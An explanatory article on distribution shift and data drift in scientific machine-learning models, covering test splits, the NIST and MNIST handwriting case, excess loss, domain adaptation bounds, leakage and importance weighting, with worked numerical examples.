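# Distribution shift and data drift in scientific models

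## How a scientific model is trained, tested and put to use

A scientific model built by machine learning predicts an outcome from a description of a case. It might predict a solar cell's efficiency from the composition of a material, a patient's risk of death from their records, or an experiment's probable result from its outline. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes rather than writing its prediction rule by hand, and other people then apply it to cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of cases the model learned from and the distribution of cases people use it on. Data drift is distribution shift that develops over time while the model is in use, as when a hospital replaces its scanners or starts admitting a different mix of patients.

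Some scientific models learn from measurements, such as laboratory readings on a few thousand compounds or monitoring data from an intensive care unit. Others, called literature-trained models, learn from published text or records of past studies. This group includes large language models, which learn to predict the next word across very large collections of text.

Both kinds can fail when the cases change. How do errors caused by distribution shift differ from the errors that any model makes on familiar cases? Why do new questions, whose answers were not in the record when the model was trained, so easily lead to errors caused by shift? Can the people who run a model notice the change in time to act?

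### Training and expected error

Training starts from a set of examples, each of which pairs an input x (the description) with a known outcome y. A loss function puts a number on the cost of predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. For a yes-or-no question the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a quantity such as a melting point it is often the squared difference. In the account of Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook of machine learning, training is an optimisation problem. From some family of candidate functions, a procedure looks for the one with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

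R_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A small value of R_S is not yet worth much. A program that stored every training example in a table and looked up the answers would reach zero loss on them and have nothing to offer on a new case. What a user cares about is the expected error, the average loss over all the cases that might come along:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

The capital letters stand for a case drawn at random, and E for the average over such draws. Hardt and Recht call the difference R(f) − R_S(f) the generalisation gap. Developers need a low training loss as well as a small gap, because a model that gives the same answer to every question has almost no gap but is almost always useless.

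Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because nobody has all the cases. To reason about it, statisticians assume that every training example and every later case is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This is the independent-draws assumption, abbreviated "i.i.d." for "independent and identically distributed". The training distribution is the distribution from which a model's training examples can be regarded as drawn.

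The assumption has two parts, and either can fail without the other. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about which example comes next. "Identically distributed" means that the source does not change. Hardt and Recht give the example of a survey that picks each respondent uniformly at random from all eligible voters in the United States. Even in such a survey, some people cannot be reached, others decline to answer, and the electorate changes from year to year. Scientific data are seldom sampled this systematically, since laboratories measure the compounds they find promising and hospitals record the patients who arrive.

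### What a random test split guarantees

The standard way to estimate a model's expected error is to test it on data held back from training. Developers shuffle their examples, set aside perhaps a fifth as a test set, train on the rest, and compute the average loss on the test set. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes this random split as a way of emulating independent draws from a single distribution. If the emulation is accurate, the test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new cases from that distribution.

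The precision of the estimate is known too. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the test set has m cases, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the probability that the test error and the expected error differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 test cases, the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the expected error with a probability of at least 95%. With 1,000 cases, the margin widens to 4.3 points. As *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out, the method is appealing because it requires no further assumptions about how the world produces the data. The bound holds for any model, from a straight line to a network with millions of parameters, provided that its developers settled on the model before they looked at the test cases.

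This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the average loss of one fixed model on further independent draws from the distribution that produced the whole data set. Shuffling makes the training and test parts resemble each other even when the data set is a poor sample of the cases on which somebody will later use the model. *No Free Delivery Service* stresses that it is an assumption about data collection, which cannot be guaranteed, that the test cases come from the target population.

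In their textbook, Hardt and Recht describe experiments in which researchers built new test sets for two popular collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested was substantially less accurate on the new images. Hardt and Recht conclude that good test results give good reason to expect the same performance only on more data from the same source.

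It is harder to notice when training and test data are not independent. In biomedicine, a data set may contain many images or cells from only a few dozen specimens, and *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) argues that data from one specimen may well be correlated. A random split then puts pieces of the same specimen on both sides, and a model can score well by recognising the specimen. Duplicates cause a similar problem in research on perovskites, a family of crystalline materials used in solar cells. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) reports that the field's main database contains so many of them that random splits inflate the scores of models that only recall old recipes. The paper proposes keeping all data from one publication, or one institution, on the same side of the split, and testing on results later than any in the training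 set. The choice of split also affects how models compare. Neural networks and tree-based models may appear to perform equally well on weak splits, but the neural networks did significantly better on unseen institutions and later discoveries.

A model can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the science. Across five prediction tasks, *Clever Materials* (2026) found that a model can use chemical descriptors to infer bibliographic facts about the publication a material came from. These facts alone sometimes predict the material's property nearly as well as a conventional model does. The effect was strong in some tasks and absent for battery capacity. Standard validation does not reliably reveal it, because patterns shared by the training papers also appear in the test papers.

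The guarantee also weakens when developers adjust a model after testing it and then reuse the test set, because the later models are no longer independent of that set. Hardt and Recht show that for k models, all chosen in advance, the largest gap between test error and expected error grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n), where n is now the number of test cases. If each model depends on the scores of the earlier ones, the gap can grow as √(k/n), which is much larger when k is large.

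### The NIST handwriting case

An early and well-documented failure of the assumption involved handwritten digits. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau held a competition for programs that read isolated handwritten characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that the training samples came from forms that 2,100 permanent Census field workers had filled out and returned. The official test samples came from 500 high-school students, who completed the forms as a short exercise in mathematics and science classes.

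Many competitors had held back part of the Census workers' digits to check their programs, and on these they measured error rates below 1%. Their results on the official test were much worse, as LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, recalled in 1995. The competition scores do not isolate the cause, because entrants were free to train on data of their own. A follow-up experiment by NIST comes closer. Its staff trained one type of classifier on the digits of 450 writers from one group, tested it on writers from both groups, and then exchanged the groups. Wilkinson and colleagues report these error rates:

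| | Tested on Census workers' digits | Tested on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Census workers' digits | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students' digits | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A developer with only the Census data would have measured a 1.7% error rate on a held-out sample, which would have been correct for Census workers. On the students' digits, the same classifier made four times as many errors. Only part of the increase comes from the mismatch, because the students' digits were also harder to classify. A classifier trained on other students still got 3.8% of them wrong. The remaining three percentage points are the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a comparable model trained on the same kind of data as the test cases.

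Part of the mismatch came from the European seven, which has a bar through its stem and was far more common among the students. The Kodak team entered two versions of its system that were identical except that one had crossed sevens added to its training data. That version had an error of 4.1% on the official test, compared with 4.7% for the other.

Wilkinson and colleagues at NIST described the hypothesis about the two groups of writers as not proven, because different software had cut the individual characters out of the two sets of forms. The older version, used on the Census forms, produced 9% fewer isolated digits. If it failed mostly on the difficult ones, the Census set was clean partly because those digits were missing. The distinction would have mattered little to a user of such a program, since a change in how the forms are processed is also a distribution shift.

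LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories responded by mixing the two sources. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then added Census workers' digits until each set had 60,000 images. No writer appeared in both sets. The result, MNIST ("modified NIST"), became one of the most heavily used data sets in machine learning. Its public test set has only 10,000 images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced these to their writers and found 5,001 images by students and 4,999 by just 48 Census workers.

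The remix restored the independent-draws assumption, at least approximately, by changing the population that the test error describes. In MNIST, that population is half students and half Census workers, a mixture that exists nowhere outside the data set. Yadav and Bottou note that the Census workers' clean images contribute little to the total error. An overall error of 1% would therefore correspond to about 2% on the students' digits alone.

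Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, used the same images in a more realistic task. She assembled them into five-digit US postal codes, each in one person's handwriting, and used these to test classifiers trained on MNIST. One of the classifiers, a support vector machine, misread 2.07% of single digits on the ordinary test. If errors occurred independently in each digit at that rate, about 9.9% of the codes would contain a mistake, but only 7.0% did. Postal codes contain the ten digits in different proportions from MNIST, which probably explains part of the difference, and errors that cluster in one person's handwriting would also lower the figure. The shift was favourable on average, but the error rate ranged from 1% for codes in part of Massachusetts to 13% for those in Puerto Rico.

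MNIST also offers a way to check how much repeated testing on the same images distorts results. The other 50,000 test images were lost for about 25 years, so hardly anyone could have tuned a model to them. When Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them, a network of 1990s design had an error rate of 1.08% (±0.1 points) on the recovered images, compared with 0.82% (±0.2 points) on the public test set. The published error rates were a little too low, but the ranking of methods mostly held. Reusing the test set seems to have done much less damage here than the worst-case theory allows, and much less than the change of writers and forms did in 1992.

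### Probabilities, dates and records

Many scientific models output a probability, which cannot be fully assessed by counting right and wrong answers. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, that is, if P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every value r of the prediction R. For example, among all patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk of infection, one in ten develops an infection. Calibration alone does not make a model informative. If 10% of all patients develop the infection, a model that assigns 10% to everybody is calibrated but does not help a doctor identify which patients need attention.

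The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A constant guess of 0.5 always scores 0.25, because the difference is 0.5 whatever the outcome. In the hospital just described, the constant prediction of 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If infections become three times as common and the model is unchanged, its score rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, the same as a constant guess of 0.5, and the model is no longer calibrated.

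The training cutoff, the date after which no material entered the training data, is particularly important for a literature-trained model. Thomas and colleagues observe that much of the text used to train large language models is years old when training begins, whereas the text the models process in use often dates from after the cutoff. They also measured the vocabulary, grammar and subject matter of three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025, and found that all of these moved steadily away from where they started. A random split cannot capture that movement beyond the cutoff, because the data contain no later text.

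Once a model is in use, its operators depend on telemetry and ground-truth labels. Telemetry here means the continuous automatic record of a deployed system's inputs, outputs and operating conditions, not the remote monitoring of a patient's vital signs, as it can in hospitals. A ground-truth label is the verified outcome against which a prediction is scored, such as a biopsy result or a laboratory measurement. Telemetry is available almost at once, whereas labels may take months and for some cases never arrive. If a model predicts whether patients will survive the coming year, its operators can inspect today's inputs and predictions this evening, but they must wait a year for all the labels needed to calculate today's error rate.

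## Ordinary error and error caused by shift

Once the labels arrive, operators may find that the error rate is higher than the developers measured, but they still do not know why. The new cases may be harder for any model to predict, and the model may also fit them poorly because it learned from a different kind of case. Retraining on new cases can correct the poor fit but does little about the added difficulty, so operators need to know how much of the increase comes from each.

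### Where in-distribution error comes from

In-distribution error is the error a model makes on new cases from its training distribution. Write R* for the lowest expected error that any rule could reach with the same inputs, R(f_H) for the expected error of the best function in the family the developers chose, and R(f) for that of the function their training procedure found. Then

R(f) = R* + [R(f_H) − R*] + [R(f) − R(f_H)]

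R* comes from noise in the outcome. If 10% of patients with identical records die within a year, the best possible rule predicts survival for all of them and is wrong one time in ten. The amount of noise depends on which inputs are recorded, since another blood test might tell these patients apart. R(f_H) − R* is the error added by using a model family that cannot fit the relation, as when developers fit a straight line to a curve. R(f) − R(f_H) is the error added by having too little data, which leads the training procedure to fit chance patterns in the sample.

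More data from the same source reduces only the cost of having too little. Under shift, that may not be the cost that matters. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an upper limit on the error of a model that developers train on one distribution and use on another. The limit is a sum of four terms:

- the lowest error that any function in the family could reach on the new cases;
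- a sampling term proportional to √(v/n), where n is the number of training examples and v is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility (the largest number of cases that its functions can label in every possible way);
- a term for the change in the relation from input to outcome;
- a term for the distance between the two input distributions.

Only the sampling term contains n, so using a hundred times as much training data divides that term by ten and leaves the two shift terms unchanged.

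A small calculation shows that the error can stay high however much data is collected from the old range, which an upper limit alone does not prove. Suppose that the outcome is y = x², without noise, and that developers fit a straight line to unlimited data with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. On cases with x spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of 1.34, about 240 times as large, and more data from the old range would not reduce this error. A line fitted to the new range has an error of 0.0056 again, so the new cases are no harder to fit than the old ones, and the whole increase comes from the mismatch between the two ranges.

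More data from the original source does help when the new cases are of a kind that was rare but not absent in training, because a larger sample contains more such cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of type A cases and 40% of type B cases. In the training distribution, 90% of cases are type A, so the in-distribution error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. A clinic then uses the model on a population in which the two types are equally common. The error there is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, although the model's error rate on each type is unchanged.

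Chance does not explain a rise in the error rate from 8.5% to 22.5% when each rate is measured on a different set of 1,000 cases. The standard error of the first rate is √(0.085 × 0.915 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, and that of the second is about 1.3 points. The 14-point rise is nearly nine times the standard error of the difference between the two rates.

To find out how much of it comes from mismatch, the developers train a second model in the same way on the same number of cases from the new population. It sees five times as many type B cases as the original did and makes fewer errors on them, at a small cost on type A:

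| | Type A | Type B | 90/10 mix | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Model retrained on the 50/50 mix | 6.5% | 29.5% | 8.8% | 18% |

Even a model trained for the new population gets 18% of cases wrong. Harder cases therefore account for 9.5 points (from 8.5% to 18%) of the 14-point rise, and the mismatch between the original model and the new population accounts for the other 4.5 points (from 18% to 22.5%).

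"Harder" means harder for this kind of model with this much data. The 18% includes all the ordinary sources of error, measured on the new population. A better family of functions, or an extra measurement that helps with type B, might lower it considerably.

### Excess loss

The same calculation works for any loss. Let L(s,t) be the expected loss on distribution t of a model trained on distribution s. The rise that operators observe splits into two parts:

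L(s,t) − L(s,s) = [L(t,t) − L(s,s)] + [L(s,t) − L(t,t)]

The difference L(t,t) − L(s,s) is the change in difficulty, and L(s,t) − L(t,t) is the excess loss. Thomas and colleagues use excess loss to compare language models trained on single years of web text, because text from some years is harder to predict.

The NIST handwriting experiment shows why the observed rise in error can mislead. The classifier trained on students' digits did slightly better on Census workers' digits than on those of other students, so judging by the error rate alone, the shift did no harm. But the Census workers' digits were easier to classify, which hid the mismatch. The classifier's error on them was 1.8 points higher than that of a classifier trained on Census workers' digits.

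To measure excess loss, the developers need enough labelled data from the new distribution to train a second model and test both. They also need more test cases than they needed to detect the rise in error. If they test the two models of the worked example on separate samples of 1,000 new cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so an excess loss of 4.5 points is only two and a half standard errors from zero. Testing both models on the same cases usually reduces the standard error, because many cases are easy or hard for both.

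The comparison is fair only if the second model has had similar training. If the original was trained on 50,000 cases and the second on the 2,000 that the clinic has labelled so far, L(t,t) includes a large error from having too little data. The excess loss is then too small and may be negative. A negative value means that retraining on those 2,000 cases alone would produce a worse model than the original.

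### A bound on the error in use

Before any new labels exist, nobody can calculate the excess loss. A well-known theorem limits the error in use instead. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for yes-or-no outcomes. For every model h in a family H,

error_t(h) ≤ error_s(h) + ½·D(s,t) + λ

Here error_s(h) is the error on the training distribution, which an ordinary test set estimates.

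D(s,t) is a divergence between the two input distributions. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. D is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of models. It does not depend on the outcomes, because whether two models agree on an input does not depend on the right answer.

Operators can therefore estimate the divergence from unlabelled cases by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If e is the error of the best such classifier on samples of equal size, half the divergence is 1 − 2e. This is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 50%), 0.2 when e is 40%, and 1 when it separates the two sets perfectly. A value of 1 makes the bound useless, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

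The classifier has to come from the family whose members mark the cases on which two models in H disagree. Finding the best member usually takes too much computation, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it. The same data can also have a small divergence for one family of models and a large one for another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intermingled samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a more flexible one separates fairly well.

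The last term, λ, is the joint error of h*, the model in the family with the lowest total error on the two distributions: λ = error_s(h*) + error_t(h*). It is large when no model in the family suits both distributions, for instance because the relation from input to outcome has changed. Calculating λ requires the error of h* on the new cases, which can't be calculated without their outcomes, however many unlabelled inputs are available.

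The bound has a short proof. On the new cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The two models disagree on the new cases at most ½·D more often than on the old ones. On the old cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most error_s(h) + error_s(h*) of the time. Adding this sum, ½·D and the error of h* on the new cases gives the bound.

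In the worked example, the bound is true but very loose. Suppose the family contains two models that disagree on all type B cases and no others. They disagree on 10% of the old cases and 50% of the new ones, so half the divergence is at least 40 points. If no model has a lower total error than the retrained one, λ is 8.8 + 18 = 26.8 points. The bound is then at least 8.5 + 40 + 26.8 = 75.3%, more than three times the actual error of 22.5%.

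Estimating the divergence from samples loosens the bound further, because the full theorem adds a margin of 4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each distribution and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a modest family with v = 10 and a confidence of 95%, the margin is 57 percentage points with 10,000 cases from each distribution and 7 with a million. The theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

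The theory is also useful once a few new labels exist. Ben-David and colleagues extended the analysis to training on a weighted mixture of old and new labelled cases. As Redko and colleagues explain, the best weight for the old cases falls to zero once there are at least v/A² new ones, where A is the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling margin and λ. With v = 10 and A = 0.1, adding old data does more harm than good beyond 1,000 new labels, according to the theory. The formula comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, so it is a rough guide at best.

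### What no method can guarantee without new labels

The bound applies even to a method that ignores the new inputs during training. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that methods that adapt to the unlabelled new cases also need, in general, both a small divergence and a small λ.

In their setting, a learning method receives any number of labelled cases from the training distribution and unlabelled cases from the new one. By the bound above, a small divergence and a small λ together are enough for success. Many researchers had relied instead on covariate shift, the assumption that the inputs change in frequency while the relation from input to outcome stays the same. Ben-David and colleagues show that this assumption cannot replace either condition. If covariate shift holds but only the divergence or only λ is small, every method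 can fail on some distributions. For any method and any sample size, some assignment of outcomes gives an error of at least 50%, no better than a coin toss, with a probability of at least one half.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two problems with identical labelled training data that require different predictions on some new cases. Suppose the unlabelled new inputs are also identical, and the right answers are opposite on all of them. A method that receives the same data produces the same model for both problems. The model's error rates on the new inputs add up to 100% across the two problems, so its error rate is at least 50% on one of them.

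Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which training cases and new cases alternate at equal distances along a line. All the training cases have outcome 0 and all the new ones have outcome 1. Each model predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. As the points move closer together, the divergence shrinks towards zero, because no interval contains many more points of one kind than of the other. Covariate shift holds, since no point has two different outcomes. But a model that predicts all the training cases correctly is wrong about nearly all the new ones.

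The two distributions in this contrived example share no inputs, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point a tiny probability would not change the result. They also note that in realistic problems the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, so the same input is unlikely to appear in samples from both distributions. When no input appears in both, the data cannot contradict the assumption of covariate shift, and the assumption alone gives little information about the new cases.

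A more reasonable objection is that real relations seldom flip between neighbouring points, and such smoothness does help. Redko and colleagues report that a very simple method, giving each new case the outcome of its nearest neighbour in the training data, can reach any desired accuracy with no cases from the new distribution. This requires that covariate shift holds, the relation is smooth, and the training distribution covers every region where new cases occur. The number of training cases needed also grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

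Making up for the lack of a single label can take a very large amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) studied a problem in which all the new cases have the same outcome and the method must determine which one. The training data cover all the new inputs, but half of the training cases lie elsewhere and have the opposite outcome. One labelled new case would settle the matter. Without one, the method needs an input that occurs in both the training data and the new sample. As in the birthday problem, the number of cases required grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. By the formula that Redko and colleagues give, no method can then guarantee an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence from fewer than about 812,000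 cases. Most of these can be unlabelled cases from the new distribution, which are often much cheaper than labels.

The theorems also apply to two popular ways of adapting a model. One is reweighting, which gives training cases more influence the more they resemble the new ones. In an example adapted from Ben-David and colleagues, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The model predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it, and the best cut-off is 0.85, with an error of 5%. If all the new inputs lie above 0.95 and the relation between input and outcome has not changed, this model gets them all wrong, and reweighting corrects every error by moving the cut-off to 1. If the relation has also changed and the outcome above 0.95 is now 0, the original model gets them all right and the reweighted one gets them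 all wrong. The developers would have the same labelled data and new inputs in both situations, so they could not tell from these whether reweighting would help.

The other approach reduces the divergence by transforming the inputs until the old and new distributions look alike. But *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the transformed distributions match and the training error is low, yet the model can still fail on the new cases. The transformation may remove information that the model needs, since the origin of a case can be relevant to its outcome, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. The same work describes a more cautious line of research, in which the learning method must either produce a model with low error on the new cases or reject them as too different.

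### Overfitting, leakage and underspecification

A model can perform worse than expected on new cases for reasons other than shift. The most familiar is overfitting, in which the model learns accidental patterns in its training sample. A random test split reveals overfitting before anyone uses the model. In the worked example, the 8.5% error already includes any overfitting, so overfitting alone does not explain the later rise to 22.5%.

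Leakage is harder to catch because it makes the test itself unreliable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared their data. The relationship does not exist in the population the researchers make claims about, so their performance estimates are usually too high. In one study, the inputs to a model that predicted high blood pressure included the use of blood-pressure drugs.

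Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews of errors in machine learning from 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every one, affecting 294 papers in total. They regard this total as a lower bound, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

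Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage include duplicates that fall on both sides of a split, as in the perovskite database, and preparation steps, such as filling in missing values, applied to the training and test data together. Another type is a test set that does not come from the population of interest, which is where leakage overlaps with distribution shift. They cite a study in which models trained to detect pneumonia on images from one hospital did not generalize to another. This counts as leakage if the researchers claimed that their model detects pneumonia in general, because their test set did not represent that wider population. If they claimed only that it works in the first hospital, the test was sound and the failure in the second is ordinary distribution shift.

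Leakage can also make a shift look larger than it is. If it had lowered the measured error in the worked example from 8.5% to 5%, the apparent rise would have been 17.5 points, of which 3.5 would have appeared on any fresh cases, even from the original population. If the developers prepare the new data with the same faulty procedure, their estimate of L(t,t) will also be too low, which makes the excess loss, and therefore the mismatch, seem too large.

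Underspecification means that several models do equally well on cases from the training distribution but differ on others, so the training data and the test score are not enough to choose between them. Suppose the developers of the diagnostic model train it again from a different random starting point, and the new version errs on 6% of type A cases and 31% of type B cases. Both versions have an error of 8.5% on the 90/10 mix, but on the 50/50 mix the original has an error of 22.5% and the new version 18.5%. Measured against the retrained model's 18%, the excess loss is 4.5 points for the original and 0.5 for the new version, so nearly all of the mismatch was due to an arbitrary choice during training. The developers could have seen the difference beforehand only by breaking down their test results by type.

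Here the shift exposes a weakness that the model had from the beginning, and fixing it may not require retraining. A small labelled sample of new cases may be enough to choose between existing versions of the model, even if it is far too small to train another.

Disagreement between two versions of a model can reveal errors even before the new cases are labelled. If the outcome is yes or no, at least one version is wrong wherever they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the new cases, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because versions trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

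## Changes in inputs, in outcomes and in the relation between them

Excess loss measures how badly a model fits its new cases, but it doesn't identify what has changed. The kind of change matters because a correction that improves predictions after one kind can worsen them after another.

Let P(x,y) be the probability that a case has input x and outcome y. It factors in two directions:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

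P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given the input, which is what a predictive model tries to learn. P(y) is the frequency of each outcome, and P(x|y) describes the inputs typical of each outcome. With p for the training distribution and q for the new one, the three kinds of shift are:

- **Covariate shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x).
- **Label shift:** q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y).
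- **Concept shift:** q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), and q(x|y) ≠ p(x|y) as well.

The last condition is needed because label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. During an epidemic, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, although pneumonia causes coughing as often as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) therefore reserves the term concept shift for cases in which both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change.

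The direction of cause and effect can suggest which kind of shift to expect. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that label shift is a suitable assumption for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms and an outbreak can change how common a disease is without necessarily changing its symptoms. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a material's structure determines its properties.

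### Examples and effects

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives a clinical example of covariate shift, in which a model trained on elderly patients is now used for younger ones while the diagnostic logic stays the same. In chemistry, *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a change of molecular scaffold, the core structure of a candidate drug, as covariate shift.

The winter rise in pneumonia cases is a standard clinical example of label shift. In physics, label shift would occur if developers trained a classifier on a simulation in which half the collisions contained a certain decay, then applied it to an experiment where the decay is rare but leaves the same tracks. A similar problem arises when researchers use a model to forecast whether studies will replicate in a field whose replication rate differs from that in the training data.

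Concept shift occurs in medicine when a new guideline assigns a different diagnosis to the same findings. Zou and colleagues give an example from materials science, the calculation of band gaps (the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material). The PBE method tends to underestimate the gap, while the HSE06 method is more accurate but takes more computation. A model trained on PBE values has the wrong target when its users want HSE06 values, even for the same materials.

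The three kinds of shift affect a model's performance differently. One part of performance is ranking, the model's ability to score cases with the outcome higher than cases without it. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it.

| | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
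| Covariate shift | Varies with the mix of easy and hard cases | May improve or worsen | Survives if the model has learned the true P(y\|x) for the new inputs |
| Label shift | Varies with the share of each outcome | Stays the same | Fails until somebody corrects for the new prevalence |
| Concept shift | Usually worsens | May survive, worsen or reverse | Usually fails |

Even a perfect model can rank patients less well after covariate shift. If the new patients all have nearly the same risk, their inputs give the model little basis for ranking them.

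Under label shift, the AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each outcome group. Accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose a test detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. When prevalence falls from 20% to 10%, its error rate falls from 12% to 11%, but the proportion of flagged patients who are ill drops from 67% to 47%.

Real cases often combine these changes. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the models' ability to rank patients by risk remained stable over nine years while their calibration deteriorated. They attribute the deterioration to changes in both the event rate and the relation between predictors and outcome. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) predicted antibiotic resistance from hospital records. In 21 matched comparisons,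 the AUROC was about 0.04 lower when the models were tested on later patients than when patients were split at random, a drop that label shift alone would not be expected to cause.

### Importance weighting and its limits

Under covariate shift, developers can estimate the loss on new cases from old labelled ones. Let L(x) be a model's average loss on cases with input x. It depends only on the model and on P(y|x), so it is the same in both distributions. The expected loss on the new distribution is then

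Σ q(x) · L(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x)

The right-hand side is the average loss over old cases, with each case weighted by the ratio of new to old input density. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this result to Shimodaira (2000). Reweighting means training a model to minimise this weighted loss.

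In the earlier worked example, a diagnostic model erred on 5% of type A cases and 40% of type B cases, and the mix of A and B changed from 90/10 to 50/50. Each type A case therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each type B case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%, which equals the error on the new population and can be calculated without new labels.

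When a model has many inputs, developers usually have to estimate the ratio. They can use a classifier like the one that estimates the divergence. If they train it on equal numbers of old and new inputs, and it gives an input a calibrated probability c of being new, the ratio is c/(1 − c).

Large weights make the estimate less precise, because a few cases dominate it. By a common approximation, 1,000 weighted cases carry as much information as 1,000/E[w²] unweighted ones, where E[w²] is the average squared weight. In the example, that is about 360 cases. If type B had made up only 1% of the old cases, each type B case would have a weight of 50, and the 1,000 cases would be equivalent to about 40 unweighted ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes using an exponent to shrink the weights towards 1. This reduces the variance but leaves part of the shift uncorrected,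 and the best exponent depends on unknown features of the problem.

Weighting may also have little effect on neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights affected the model early in training, but that for most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1 the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. A likely reason is that a sufficiently flexible network can fit all its training cases, so it no longer has to accept larger errors on some to reduce errors on others. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect.

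All of this requires the old support to cover the new one. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have non-zero probability under it. If an input has p(x) = 0 and q(x) > 0, no old case exists to receive the weight, and the weighted average leaves that input out. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted loss equals the new loss when the old support covers the new one, and is otherwise too low for every model. (They assume that the loss is always positive.)

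Suppose the new population is 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, and the training data contain no type C cases. The weighted error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 18%. The true error is 18% plus a fifth of the error rate on type C, so it is between 18% and 38%. Rescaling the weights to average 1 would give 22.5%, which assumes that the model does as well on type C as it does on average across the other two types.

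This is the most important case for a new question. A question is often new because nobody has studied its combination of material, method or population, so the record may contain nothing comparable to reweight. Reweighting still produces a number, without any warning. Fang and colleagues add that standard tests for distribution shift are poor at showing whether the support has changed, since they give a positive result either way.

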